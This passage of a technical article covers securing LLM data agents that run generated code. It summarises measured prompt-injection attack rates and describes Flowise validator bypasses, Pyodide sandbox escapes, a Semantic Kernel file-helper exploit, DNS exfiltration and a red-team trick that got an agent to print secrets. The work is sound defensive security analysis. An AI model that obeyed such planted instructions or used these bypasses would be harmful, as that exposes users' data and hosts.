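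Ma and colleagues suggest that a call to `exec` or `eval` is easy to find and isolate, whereas a generated query could go wrong in many ways. In one LlamaIndex flaw, a model could write SQL that used SQLite's `ATTACH` command to create files on the server. A repair program blocked any query containing the word "attach", including harmless ones. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a SQLite feature that blocks the operation itself.

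Other factors, such as programming language and severity, may explain some of the gap in repair rates. The odds of repairing one of the 41 flaws were 0.58 times the odds for the others before any adjustment, and 0.78 times after adjusting for all the factors the researchers considered. Still, if a team finds a path to a sink in its own agent, a coding tool might not close it properly.

### Attacks on six working systems

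The most detailed measurements of attacks on data agents come from Wang and colleagues. They tested four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial services (Databricks Genie and BigQuery's conversational agent). For each of 14 techniques, they wrote five attack templates and adapted each one to five databases, which made 350 attacks per agent. BigQuery's agent supports only SQL, so they ran only 275 against it. Repeat runs on three other models brought the total to 3,075 tests.

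The techniques have three goals, each measured differently. Hijacking makes the agent do or disclose something unauthorised, and is measured by how far the effect spreads, which the researchers call the blast radius. Misleading makes the agent report the attacker's figure, and is measured by how far the answer is from that figure. Draining wastes resources, and is measured against the time and tokens a normal request uses.

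The fourth measure, the attack success rate, sets a threshold for success on each of these. A hijack succeeded if it had any unauthorised effect. A misleading attack had to bring the answer within 10% of the attacker's figure, and a draining attack had to use more than five times the normal resources.

| Goal | Technique | Open-source agents | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack | Planted Python or shell code | 16–68% | 0% | Not tested |
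| Hijack | Planted SQL | 0–48% | 0% | 24% |
| Hijack | Long session that crowds out the rules | 0–64% | 0% | 24% |
| Hijack | Forged claim of wider access | 24–56% | 0% | 0% |
| Hijack | Protected data rebuilt by the user's queries | 8–44% | 0% | 12% |
| Hijack | Protected data rebuilt by the agent's own queries | 20–40% | 4% | 12% |
| Mislead | False fact in a data field | 0–40% | 24% | 8% |
| Mislead | False fact carried over from an uploaded file | 8–76% | 44% | Not tested |
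| Mislead | Document that contradicts a table | 0–100% | 80% | 84% |
| Mislead | Forged policy document | 8–68% | 80% | 88% |
| Drain | One very expensive query | 4–60% | 24% | 12% |
| Drain | Reconciling SQL with Python | 12–20% | 40% | Not tested |
| Drain | Many pointless lines of enquiry | 4–68% | 76% | 16% |
| Drain | Repetitive searching | 0–56% | 80% | 0% |

The most important difference between Databricks and DB-GPT was how often hijacks succeeded, which an average over all 14 techniques would hide. Only one of the 150 hijacks worked on Databricks, compared with 61 on DB-GPT. Across all techniques, 113 of 350 attacks (32%) succeeded against Databricks and 126 (36%) against DB-GPT. Most of the successful attacks on Databricks caused wrong answers or wasted computing.

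Only the planted Python or shell code aims directly at running a program outside the database, which is what the supplier's note tries to do. It was the most effective kind of hijack on the open-source agents. Its success rate alone doesn't tell us what the code could reach, however. The blast radius does, and the researchers could measure it only on the open-source agents, whose internal logs they could read. The percentages they published for all six kinds of hijack correspond to these counts:

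| Furthest effect of the attack | DB-GPT | Other three agents together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 324 |
| A single answer | 16 | 34 |
| The rest of the session | 28 | 67 |
| The agent's container or sandbox | 17 | 0 |
| The host machine, the network or files outside the workspace | 0 | 25 |
| Total attempts | 150 | 450 |

Of the 600 hijack attempts, 187 succeeded by the researchers' definition, but only 25 (about 4% of all attempts) reached the host, the network or unauthorised files. Some of these set up scheduled tasks that would keep repeating the attacker's actions.

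The 25 cases aren't a count of sandbox escapes. DeepAnalyze, for instance, runs generated code inside its own process, so there is no sandbox to escape. DB-GPT uses a Docker container, and none of the attacks on it escaped the container. Planted code worked on DB-GPT 17 times, and these are probably its 17 container-level cases.

DataInterpreter blocked 76% of the hijacks, but this figure could easily mislead, because most of the blocks happened when it failed to connect to the database and never read the planted text. DataInterpreter also accounted for 14 of the 25 most serious cases. LAMBDA has a second agent that inspects code for errors rather than attacks.

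The refusals behind the zero for planted code on Databricks are good evidence that the service resists this kind of planted text, but they don't show what code could reach if an attack succeeded. Wang and colleagues deliberately did not try to take over the host machines of the commercial services, and they couldn't see inside them.

The retailer has more reason to worry about a supplier's report that contradicts the sales table. Both commercial services would often use the report's figures instead of the table's, and the attack would not need to run any code. DeepAnalyze gave the attacker's figure in all 25 such tests, even when the researchers required a match within 1%.

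### Do newer models resist?

In the repeat runs by Wang and colleagues, changing DB-GPT's model roughly halved the number of successful hijacks. With the original model, DeepSeek-V3.2, 61 of the 150 attempts had succeeded. That fell to 32 with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and to 34 with Gemini 3 Flash. The three replacements had different weaknesses despite their similar totals. GPT-5.2 resisted planted code much better than planted SQL, whereas Gemini 3 Flash did the reverse.

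A better model therefore helps, but changing models may replace one weakness with another. Attack success also varied widely between models on Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's concert website, and the attacks never worked on two of them. These comparisons don't establish a trend over time, which would require running the same attacks on successive models from one company. Some of the tested models already have successors, and the newest may do better.

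The measured rates may also be too low, because the researchers fixed all their attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker would revise the ones that failed. Ye and colleagues found that changing the style of the planted text could turn an attack that almost never worked into one that usually did, so a model that resists a fixed set of attacks may still be vulnerable to revised ones.

### Why a low success rate may not be enough

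Suppose an attack works 5% of the time. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 60 attempts has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95.4% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the success rate per attempt to 1% raises the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance from 59 to 299. That matters if a person has to type each message, but a script can easily send 299.

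Real attempts are rarely independent. The same text sent to the same model tends to get the same response, especially if the developer has turned off the randomness in the model's output. A 5% average may also conceal large differences between systems. Suppose half of all agents never fall for an attack and the other half fall for it 10% of the time. The average is still 5%, but after 60 attempts the chance of success against a randomly chosen agent is only about 50%:

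0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁶⁰) ≈ 0.499

More attempts hardly help, because half of the targets are immune. It would therefore be wrong to use the 4% of hijacks that reached the host or beyond in the formula. None of those hijacks were on DB-GPT, and more than half were on DataInterpreter.

Other kinds of dependence favour the attacker. A malicious user can rephrase a refused request, so the twentieth attempt may be much better than the first. But earlier refusals in the same conversation may make the model more likely to refuse again, and an administrator who notices the attempts can close the account.

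The supplier can't rephrase a note that has failed, but they don't have to do anything more after sending the spreadsheet. The agent may read the note again each time an analyst asks a new question about the spreadsheet, and 60 questions in a quarter would not be unusual in a busy sales department. These attempts are far from independent because they all use the same note, but the questions vary, and a note that fails when someone asks for a total may work when someone asks for a chart.

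## Can generated code be checked before it runs?

The supplier's note has to work only once in those 60 questions, so a sensible developer checks the model's reply before it reaches the backend. The weakest check searches the code for forbidden words. A stronger one parses the code and looks for forbidden operations in the syntax tree, and an even stronger one accepts only operations on an approved list. In the strongest option, the model returns a short structured plan instead of code, and the developer's own software turns the plan into a query.

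Flowise, an open-source drag-and-drop tool for building LLM applications, checked generated code by searching it for certain words. Researchers bypassed the check, the developers strengthened it, and researchers bypassed it again within weeks.

### Flowise's forbidden words

GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026) explains how Flowise's CSV Agent answers questions about an uploaded table. The agent loads the file with pandas, collects the column names and types, and puts them in a prompt with the user's question. The prompt doesn't include the rows, so the model would never see the supplier's note in its cell, but it would see an instruction in a column name. Averlon's *GHSA-v38x-c887-992f* describes an attack of this kind on a related tool, the Airtable Agent, which reads tables from an online database service.

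Flowise's prompt instructs the model to write only pandas and numpy operations, and states that code containing `import`, `exec`, `eval` and similar words will be rejected. A hijacked model can ignore these instructions, so Flowise also has a validator that compares the reply with a list of text patterns and blocks the code if any of them match. Otherwise, Flowise runs the code in Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside a JavaScript program. The way Flowise set up Pyodide gave the code a way to reach the host machine.

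One pattern was supposed to reject every import except pandas and numpy, but it tested only the first name after the word `import`. Because Python allows several imports on one line and lets the programmer rename each, an attacker could import pandas and then the `os` module under the name `pandas`. A call to run a system command then looked like a call to pandas.

*FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) credits Dre Cura and Nicholas Zubrisky, who reported the flaw to Flowise on 26 February 2026. The advisory comes from the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's programme for reporting software flaws. GitLab rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 and says version 3.1.0 fixed it.

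It's harder to say when the developers added the validator itself. OSV's *GHSA-52fh-8v99-63c2* (2026) links it to code change 5701 and a follow-up. GitLab's advisory gives 3.0.13 as the version tested, but that release's list of changes doesn't include 5701. The developers probably added the validator shortly after 3.0.13, while preparing 3.1.0, and the researchers found the flaw before 3.1.0 came out.

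Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting flowise-components package* (2026), which covers a closely related flaw in the same validator, advised users to block every import statement. Flowise's developers had done this by version 3.1.1. The application loaded pandas and numpy itself, and the validator rejected any code containing the word `import`, even inside quotation marks, so it could also block legitimate questions. For example, if a retailer kept customs charges in a column named `import`, Flowise would refuse its questions about them.

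### Eight ways past the list

GitLab published its advisory on 21 April 2026. Two days later, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), Cura reported that the stronger list didn't work either. Corgea's *Flowise* describes eight variants of the attack that passed the validator in version 3.1.1. All eight share the identifier CVE-2026-70477.

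A harmless function is enough to show how the simplest of them work. Suppose a filter forbids `max`, which finds the largest of several numbers, by searching for the word followed by an opening bracket:

```python
largest = max
largest([3, 9, 4])
```

Python returns 9, but the filter finds nothing because the bracket now follows a different word. Most of the eight variants combined more than one trick, and the tricks fall into four classes.

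- Functions renamed. Two variants gave a forbidden function a new name, as in the example. Another used a decorator, a Python notation that calls a function without putting brackets after its name.
- Names rebuilt at run time. The code joins a forbidden word from fragments, or produces it from the numeric codes of its letters. The word doesn't exist anywhere in the text that the validator reads.
- Object internals. Four variants started from an ordinary object and followed Python's internal links to something dangerous. One went through the class hierarchy, as the attack on Semantic Kernel did. Two went through frames, the records that Python keeps of functions in progress, which include the names those functions can use.
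- Strings that pandas evaluates. The `query` method treats text as an expression, so an attacker can hide the forbidden part in a string and leave pandas to run it.

Cura's demonstration program could either send a prompt injection to a working agent or replace the model with a server that returned the attacker's code. Corgea notes that the injection might need several attempts or different wording, depending on the model. The eight variants therefore prove that the validator can be bypassed, but they provide little evidence of how often a model would write such code.

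Other researchers found that the validator allowed functions analysts use every day, so an attacker hardly needed to disguise the code. DevGuard's *GHSA-x6vm-w76m-8j7g* (2026) reproduces the 38 patterns on the validator's list before version 3.1.3, and `read_pickle` isn't among them. The attacker still had to write a small class that imitates a file, because the validator blocked the usual ways of making one. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73484* adds that the validator allowed `to_csv` and `to_json`, which can write files, and VulnCheck's *Flowise before 3.1.3 Prompt Injection RCE via CSV Agent* mentions `read_json`, which can send requests to a company's internal services.

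One bypass of Flowise's validator used look-alike letters. The validator is written in JavaScript, whose patterns by default count only unaccented Latin letters, digits and the underscore as parts of a word. Python accepts many more characters in names and converts some of them to their plain equivalents when it parses a program. As OSV explains, an attacker could write a forbidden name with a mathematical bold "a". The validator's pattern wouldn't match that spelling, but Python would convert it to the forbidden name.

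This kind of mismatch also occurs outside Flowise. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) describes a survey in which the security company Adversa AI got past the command filters of ten agents that write software or operate a computer. Those filters inspected a command as text, but Bash, the program that runs commands on most Linux machines, rewrote it before running it. Filters that first split the command into its parts did better but still missed some attacks. Only Continue blocked every bypass that Adversa tried.

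OSV's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) reports that Flowise 3.1.3 fixes the flaw, but the available accounts don't adequately explain how. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-70477* claims that the new validator abandons the blocklist and rejects all imports. DevGuard's copy of the older list already rejects all imports, and the eight variants passed anyway, so rejecting imports can't be the whole change. The advisories link to a single code change for both this flaw and the unrelated one described next, which suggests that the developers did more than edit the list. Anyone who depends on the CSV Agent should upgrade, then read that change before trusting the check.

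### Code that ran before the check

Flowise also ran some code that the validator never examined. Before it prompts the model, the CSV Agent runs a short Python program to load the file. The file arrives as base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and three symbols. Flowise pasted this text between two quotation marks in the program before running it.

Base64 text can't close the quoted string, because the encoding has no quotation mark. But Flowise didn't check that the text was base64, so an attacker could send a quotation mark to close the string, followed by Python code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-69255* (2026) points out that the validator inspected only the model's code, which came later. Kamal Sentassi, who reported the flaw, used it to take over a test server running Flowise 3.1.2, with root privileges inside its container.

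This attack doesn't use prompt injection. Corgea's *Flowise*, an advisory on another report of the same flaw, describes a test that worked with a made-up key for the model provider, because the attacker's code ran before Flowise contacted any model. The attacker needed an account that could create or edit an agent. Under the default settings, anyone who then sent the agent a message would trigger the code and see only an error about an empty file. The supplier couldn't do this through the cells of a normally uploaded spreadsheet, because the encoding would turn any quotation mark in them into harmless characters.

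The preferred fix in both advisories is to keep the file's contents out of the source code. Pyodide can set a Python variable, `base64_string`, directly from JavaScript, and the program can then refer to it by name. Checking that the text contains only base64 characters would also have stopped the attack, but developers have to get that check right for each kind of value, whereas a variable is safe whatever it holds.

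Corgea's suggested replacement still leaves one setting that Flowise inserts into the same program as code. This setting lets the person who builds an agent supply their own pandas command for reading the file. Averlon's *CVE-2026-41137* reports that Flowise didn't sanitise the command before 3.1.0. Flowise then applied the word filter to it, but disguised commands passed the filter until 3.1.3, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-73486* (2026). Putting the setting's text in a variable can't solve this problem, because the setting is supposed to contain a command. Corgea recommends accepting only a few named reading functions, such as `read_csv`.

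### Why no list of dangers is complete

Even if Flowise's developers had added every name in Cura's report to the list, some later attack would still have passed. Python functions are values, so a program can rename them, store them or pass them to other functions. A program can also look up attributes and dictionary entries by names it computes while running. Each new version of pandas may also add functions that the list doesn't cover.

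Checking also has a theoretical limit, because no checker can tell for every program whether it will ever open a file. If one could, it could also tell whether any given computation finishes, by checking a program that runs the computation and opens a file only if it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out in every case. A real checker must therefore let through some dangerous programs or reject some safe ones. For code that an attacker may have influenced, it's better to reject some safe programs.

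### Inspecting the syntax tree

Parsing the code before checking it defeats the simpler ways of disguising it. Python's parser can build the syntax tree without running the code, and it converts look-alike letters, so the validator and the interpreter work from the same names. In the tree, `max` is a name whether or not a bracket follows it, so assigning a function to another name no longer hides it. For Flowise, this would mean parsing the code inside Pyodide instead of searching it in JavaScript.

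Attacks can still get past a blocklist that is applied to the syntax tree. The program can build a forbidden word from fragments, which appear in the tree as separate, harmless strings, or call a dangerous function that isn't on the list. Semantic Kernel's filter used this kind of check until Microsoft replaced it with an allowlist.

An allowlist reverses the burden. Consider the correct expression for the analyst's question:

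```python
df[df["quarter"] == "2026-Q3"].groupby("region")["amount"].sum().idxmax()
```

Its tree contains one variable (`df`), one comparison, three column names, one value, a few lookups in square brackets, and calls to three methods. A validator could accept only these kinds of node, with `df` as the only variable, `groupby`, `sum` and `idxmax` as the only methods, and no column outside a fixed list. It would reject all eight of Cura's variants without the developer needing to know about any of them.

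| Trick | Word search | Blocklist on the tree | Allowlist on the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | Usually misses it | Catches it if the plain name is listed | Catches it |
| Renamed function | Misses it if the pattern expects a bracket | Catches it if the name is listed | Catches it |
| Name rebuilt at run time | Misses it | Misses it if any permitted operation looks up names from text | Catches it, with the same exception |
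| Object internals | Misses any route not listed | Misses any route not listed | Catches it |
| Text that pandas evaluates | Misses it unless the method is listed | Misses it unless the method is listed | Catches it unless the method is permitted |
| pandas functions that open files | Misses any function not listed | Misses any function not listed | Catches any function not permitted |

The exceptions in the last column matter because each new question an analyst asks may need another method, and pandas methods weren't designed as safe building blocks. The `agg` method, for instance, accepts the name of another method as text, so a developer who permits `agg` may also have permitted methods that aren't on the list. One of the attacks on Langroid worked in much this way, through a chain of permitted dataframe methods. The validator therefore has to check each method's arguments as well as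 its name, and someone has to review the list when pandas changes.

For a filter with one comparison in it, I would expect few developers to get this wrong.

 For general analysis in pandas, the list soon becomes too long for anyone to review with confidence.

### Replacing the code with a typed plan

The alternative is to design a language so small that it has nothing dangerous in it. The model fills in a typed plan, a structure whose fields each accept only certain kinds of value, and the developer's software carries it out. For the running question, a plan might look like this:

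```json
[
  {"op": "filter", "column": "quarter", "equals": "2026-Q3"},
  {"op": "total", "column": "amount", "by": "region"},
  {"op": "largest"}
]
```

A very small compiler for such plans fits in a few lines of Python:

```python
TEXT = {"region", "quarter"}
NUMBERS = {"amount"}

def run(plan, table):
    for step in plan:
        op = step["op"]
        if op == "filter" and step["column"] in TEXT:
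            table = table[table[step["column"]] == str(step["equals"])]
        elif op == "total" and step["column"] in NUMBERS and step["by"] in TEXT:
            table = table.groupby(step["by"])[step["column"]].sum()
        elif op == "largest":
            table = table.idxmax()
        else:
            raise ValueError("step not permitted")
    return table
```

The `filter` step keeps the rows for the third quarter, `total` adds up the amounts for each region, and `largest` returns "North". The model chooses among three operators and three columns, and it can freely write only the value after `equals`.

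Suppose the supplier's note leads the model to put an injection string there, such as the harmless `2026-Q3' or 'a' == 'a`. In the retailer's old template, everything after its first quotation mark would become part of the query. The compiler above never builds source code from the plan. It compares each row's quarter with the whole string, finds no match, and is left with no rows, so `largest` stops with an error. The same would happen with a string containing a complete Python program.

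The extra operation in the note would also fail, because the plan has no operator that doubles a figure or saves a table. A model that tried to add one would trigger the "step not permitted" error. The application can log these errors, which gives the retailer a reason to look at the spreadsheet.

The same plan could run on a database, and the compiler would send the value as a bound parameter. Column names and commands can't be sent as parameters, so the compiler would take those from its own list and never copy them from the model's text.

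### What a valid plan can still do

A typed plan can answer only the questions that its designers foresaw. The compiler above can't work out which region has grown most since the same quarter last year, because that takes two totals and a subtraction. The developers can add an operator for it, and Luna shows that a longer list of operators can cover much of ordinary analysis. But they will eventually be tempted to add an operator that accepts any formula or a snippet of Python, which would bring back the sink they had removed. A sensible compromise is to answer common questions with plans and the rest with code run in a sandbox.

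The compiler can also have bugs, and the one above does. It checks each step but not the sequence, so a plan that stops after `filter` returns whole rows, including the supplier's notes column, which isn't on either list. The fix is to drop every other column before the first step and require each plan to end with a total or a single result. Compilers that generate Python or SQL as text need more care, because a single value they insert without escaping makes injection possible again. Flowise's developers made this mistake in their own file loader, which was trusted code.

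Even a perfect compiler will run a valid plan that answers the wrong question. The supplier could get the model to filter for `2025-Q3`, and the analyst would get last year's best region. Because the plan is short, ordinary software can translate it into a sentence, such as "total amount by region, quarter 2025-Q3", and show it beside the answer. This sentence is more trustworthy than a description written by the model, such as the misleading "Add visualization" label in Claude for Excel, but the analyst still has to notice the wrong year.

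Resource use is a separate problem. The three operators here can do little more than read the table once, but a `join` operator would allow the enormous joins that stalled LAMBDA. The compiler could require the joining column to have no repeated values in at least one of the tables, so that each row in the other table matches at most one row. The system would still need limits on running time and on the number of plans per question, and the database account should still restrict which rows the analyst can see.

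### A second model as reviewer

PandasAI's maintainers added a model that classifies the generated code as safe or unsafe. One advantage over the validators described above is that the model can compare the code with the question. A line that saves a table to disk is valid pandas, but it looks out of place in the answer to "which region sold most last quarter?" Code that spells out a function's name from numeric codes should also look suspicious, since no legitimate calculation needs it.

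However, the reviewer is a language model, so an attacker may be able to influence it through comments, column names and strings in the code. NVIDIA's first attack imitated a filter's approval, and the planted concert review misled Llama about the list in its own prompt. A reviewer that receives its safety rules in a prompt could make the same mistake.

The two models may also make the same errors. Suppose the supplier's note fools the first model 5% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of harmful code. If the errors were independent, 0.5% of attempts would get through. But a message that fools one model may well fool another, particularly if both come from the same company. In the worst case, the reviewer misses all the harmful code that the first model writes.

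False alarms limit how strict a reviewer can be. Suppose the retailer's staff ask 10,000 questions a month, ten of which lead to harmful code. A reviewer that catches nine of those ten but also rejects 1% of harmless code would raise about 109 alarms, of which 9 (roughly 8%) would be real. Staff who see a hundred false warnings a month will probably start to ignore them.

Those rates are invented, and there is little evidence about the real ones. Pedro and colleagues used a second model to inspect query results instead of code, and Ma and colleagues tested whether models could repair flaws, which is harder than spotting them. Neither study reports an error rate for a model that reviews pandas code, so a developer who wants one has to measure it on their own system, using attacks revised to get past the reviewer.

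A reviewer is still worth having, provided it can only reject code. The application would run the allowlist or the compiler's checks first and show the reviewer only what passed, so a fooled reviewer would leave the system no worse off than having none. The danger is that a developer might relax the other checks because the reviewer approves the code, for example when an allowlist repeatedly blocks legitimate questions.

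## What does a sandbox prevent, and what does it leave open?

Some questions need general Python, and hostile code may pass every check a developer adds, so the code should run in a sandbox. NVIDIA, whose red team got past PandasAI's checks, calls isolation the "only reliable boundary" because no filter for generated code can be complete. That is right about general Python but too strong for a typed plan with three operators, which contains no code to isolate.

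NVIDIA also considers it high risk to run the code alongside the application with no sandbox, medium risk to run it in a Docker container on the same machine, and low risk to run it on a separate machine.

### What separates the code from the host

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most kinds of sandbox limit these requests or send them to a different kernel.

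A restricted interpreter removes some of Python's functions and imports, but the generated code still runs inside the application's own process, alongside its memory and passwords. LlamaIndex, Langroid and Semantic Kernel all relied on this method, and a single overlooked way around the restrictions gave an attacker access to everything the application had.

A separate process has its own memory, but by default it can read the same files as the program that started it. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) describes a test harness that gives generated code a working folder and a time limit. The paper warns that these don't form a security boundary, and recommends a container or virtual machine with the network off. The operating system can restrict a process much more tightly. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents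 a tool that uses two Linux features, one to limit which files and ports a process can use and another to block whole classes of system call. The kernel enforces these rules, so Python code can't edit them the way it could edit PandasAI's list.

A container gives the code its own view of files, processes and networks, but it shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let the code out. gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the code and the host. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes this as preferable to a shared kernel but possibly weaker than full virtualisation. A microVM, such as Firecracker, is a small virtual machine that runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine.

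WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that run inside an engine, such as the one in a web browser. A WebAssembly program can access only its own block of memory and call only the functions that the surrounding application supplies.

Stronger isolation usually takes longer to start, though the delays are now small. Wang and Zheng, who built Sandlock, found that it added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command on a workstation, while Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. They recommend a microVM for services that run hostile code from many customers. *Kirin* (2026) reports that the slowest WebAssembly starts were five times quicker than Docker's.

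For data analysis, loading the packages takes longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that preparing a container with pandas and two other packages took 17.4 seconds when the machine had none of it stored, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the packages. With the packages already on disk and compiled, importing one took 1 to 2.8 seconds. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with the package already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

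Their system keeps a few dozen snapshots and picks the best match for each script. Over 1,535 scripts, it took an average of 0.77 seconds, compared with nearly 5 seconds using one large shared image. The average rose to 1.86 seconds on scripts from a source the system wasn't set up for. This is fast enough for a company to use a new sandbox for every question, provided it takes the snapshots before loading anyone's data.

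### Pyodide's routes back to the host

Flowise ran its generated code in Pyodide, the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. Pyodide includes a module called `js`, which gives Python code access to the JavaScript program that loaded Pyodide. That program can do little in a browser, but in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, it can normally read files and start other programs.

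SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-69264* explains that Flowise loaded Pyodide with its default options, which left the bridge open, so Python code could cross into Node.js and act with the server's permissions. Miggo's *CVE-2026-25905* describes the same mistake in `mcp-run-python`, a tool server that runs Python for AI agents. There, the code could replace the server's other tools with the attacker's versions, so an attack could affect unrelated requests.

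Developers can close the `js` bridge by giving Pyodide an empty `jsglobals` object, which SecureLayer7 recommends as an extra precaution. *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026) shows that this isn't enough. The researchers escaped from Pyodide in seven products, including the workflow tool n8n, the spreadsheet Grist and Hugging Face's agent library smolagents. All seven allowed `ctypes`, a standard Python module for calling functions written in C. Emscripten, the software that compiles Pyodide, adds functions that run text as JavaScript in the host, and sandboxed code could reach them through `ctypes`. The researchers escaped even from Grist and Terrarium, a sandbox from the AI company Cohere, although both had restricted the `js` bridge.

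WebAssembly's memory protection worked in these attacks. The code escaped the sandbox by calling functions that the host application's developers had made available to it, probably without realising.

The damage escaped code can do depends on the host. Four of the seven products used Node.js, where escaped code can do anything the server process can. Deno, another JavaScript host, blocks access to files, networks and other programs unless the developer grants it. But smolagents had granted permission to start programs. In a separate LangChain sandbox project, Tokarev and Pearl found a call that bypassed the check for this permission.

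The maintainers disagreed about who should fix the problem. n8n moved Python to a separate runner, and Hugging Face removed its WebAssembly option. The developers of two other products left the code unchanged because they considered isolation the deployer's responsibility. That position is defensible for a library that states it prominently, but not for a product sold as a sandbox.

Tokarev and Pearl recommend removing `ctypes` and unneeded Emscripten functions, then putting the whole program inside a container or another boundary enforced by the operating system. Willison's *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* instead explores running MicroPython, a smaller implementation of Python, in a WebAssembly engine that needs no JavaScript. This suits short calculations, but MicroPython can't run pandas.

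### The file helper in CVE-2026-25592

Even a sandbox that works perfectly can fail to protect the host if a trusted program outside it transfers files across the boundary, as happened in the second Semantic Kernel flaw that Microsoft described.

Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs generated Python in an Azure cloud session with its own file system. The code in that session can't access the machine where the agent runs. Analysts still need to move files in and out of the session, so the plugin has upload and download helpers that run on the agent's machine.

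In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, a developer accidentally marked the download helper as a function the model could call. Its `localFilePath` parameter set where the helper saved the file on the agent's machine, and the helper accepted any location the model chose.

An attack took two tool calls and didn't require breaking Azure's isolation. First, an injected prompt made the model run code that created a malicious script inside the cloud session, where it could do no harm. The model then called the download helper with the Windows Startup folder as the destination, so the script ran at the next sign-in.

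The upload helper in both the .NET and Python versions would read any file on the agent's machine, so a planted instruction could make it copy a private key into the session, where generated code could read it.

Microsoft removed the marker, so the model can no longer call the download helper. It also added a check that runs when developers call the helper from their own code. The check works out the full path before comparing it with a list of permitted folders, because a path can begin in a permitted folder and then use `..` to leave it. Microsoft added similar checks for uploads, but developers have to turn them on.

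Users of the .NET version need 1.71.0 or later. Microsoft's post lists only the .NET version as affected, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592* also includes the Python package before 1.39.3, which makes sense given the upload flaw. For anyone who can't upgrade, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) suggests a filter that checks each call to the helpers and allows only approved paths. A CISA assessment in the MITRE record, dated 9 February 2026, lists no known exploitation.

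The retailer could make the same mistake with a harmless-looking "save chart" tool. Trusted code should choose the folder and file name, and the model should supply only the chart.

### Settings for the supplier's spreadsheet

Suppose the retailer wants to run the analyst's pandas code in a container. The application first uses its restricted database account to export three columns, region, quarter and amount, for the grocery division. It then starts a container with gVisor, whose program is called `runsc`:

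```bash
docker run --rm -i --name job-8f3a \
  --runtime=runsc \
  --network=none \
  --user=65534:65534 --cap-drop=ALL \
  --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
  --read-only --tmpfs=/tmp:size=64m \
  --mount=type=bind,src=/srv/jobs/8f3a/sales.csv,dst=/data/sales.csv,readonly \
  --memory=1g --memory-swap=1g --cpus=1 --pids-limit=256 \
  sales-analysis python - < plan.py
```

The file `plan.py` contains a line that loads the table, followed by the model's code. Docker deletes the container when the program ends. An agent that runs several rounds of code could keep one container for the analyst's session, but shouldn't reuse it for anyone else.

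| Setting | What it stops |
|---|---|
| No network | Sending figures to the supplier, downloading a program, attacking other company servers |
| No passwords or access tokens inside | Logging in to the database or cloud account from generated code |
| Read-only input and system files | Overwriting the exported figures or altering pandas |
| New container for each session | Leaving a file or program behind for the next analyst |
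| Limits on memory, processor use and processes | Starving other programs on the same machine |
| Time limit of 30 seconds | Endless loops and very slow calculations |
| gVisor and an account with no privileges | Many attacks on the host's kernel |

The application enforces the time limit separately from the command. It keeps its own timer and runs `docker kill job-8f3a` after 30 seconds, because generated code might interfere with a timer inside the container.

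A sandbox that cuts off network access must also block the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as `example.com` into numerical addresses. Otherwise, code can hide data in a name and look it up, which sends the data to a server that the attacker controls. BeyondTrust (2026) used this method to get an interactive shell on an AWS code interpreter, even though the service was in a network mode called "Sandbox". AWS has since blocked this method.

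OpenAI's ChatGPT had a similar flaw. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that a single malicious prompt could make the isolated code environment leak a user's messages and uploaded files. Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) identifies the hidden channel as DNS and reports that OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February. Docker's `--network=none` leaves the container with no route to a DNS server, but a company that rents a sandbox should test for itself whether code inside it can make DNS lookups.

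The damage from an escape or a leak depends on which credentials the code can reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that a default role in AWS's starter kit could give the interpreter full access to the account's stored secrets and read access to all its file storage. Code running with that role could read this data without escaping the sandbox. Developers also often pass passwords to a program through environment variables, which generated code can read with one command. *OpenAI4S* (2026) describes a scientific analysis system that builds each worker's environment from an allowlist, so the worker doesn't inherit cloud credentials. If the analysis needs live data, the application can fetch it or issue a token that expires within minutes and gives access to one table.

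OpenAI4S also has a mode in which it won't start if it can't set up its sandbox. The retailer's application should do the same. If it falls back to running code on the host without a warning, it will still return "North", and nobody will notice the missing sandbox until something goes wrong.

### What still gets out

The agent's answer has to leave the container, so an attacker can use it to take data out. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how its red team did this with agents connected to chat. Network restrictions stopped the team from sending stolen credentials directly to its own machines, so it held a long conversation in which it staged a series of errors, then persuaded the agent that the secrets were the cause. The agent printed them in the chat. NVIDIA doesn't report how often this worked, but says the restrictions made attacks slower and less reliable.

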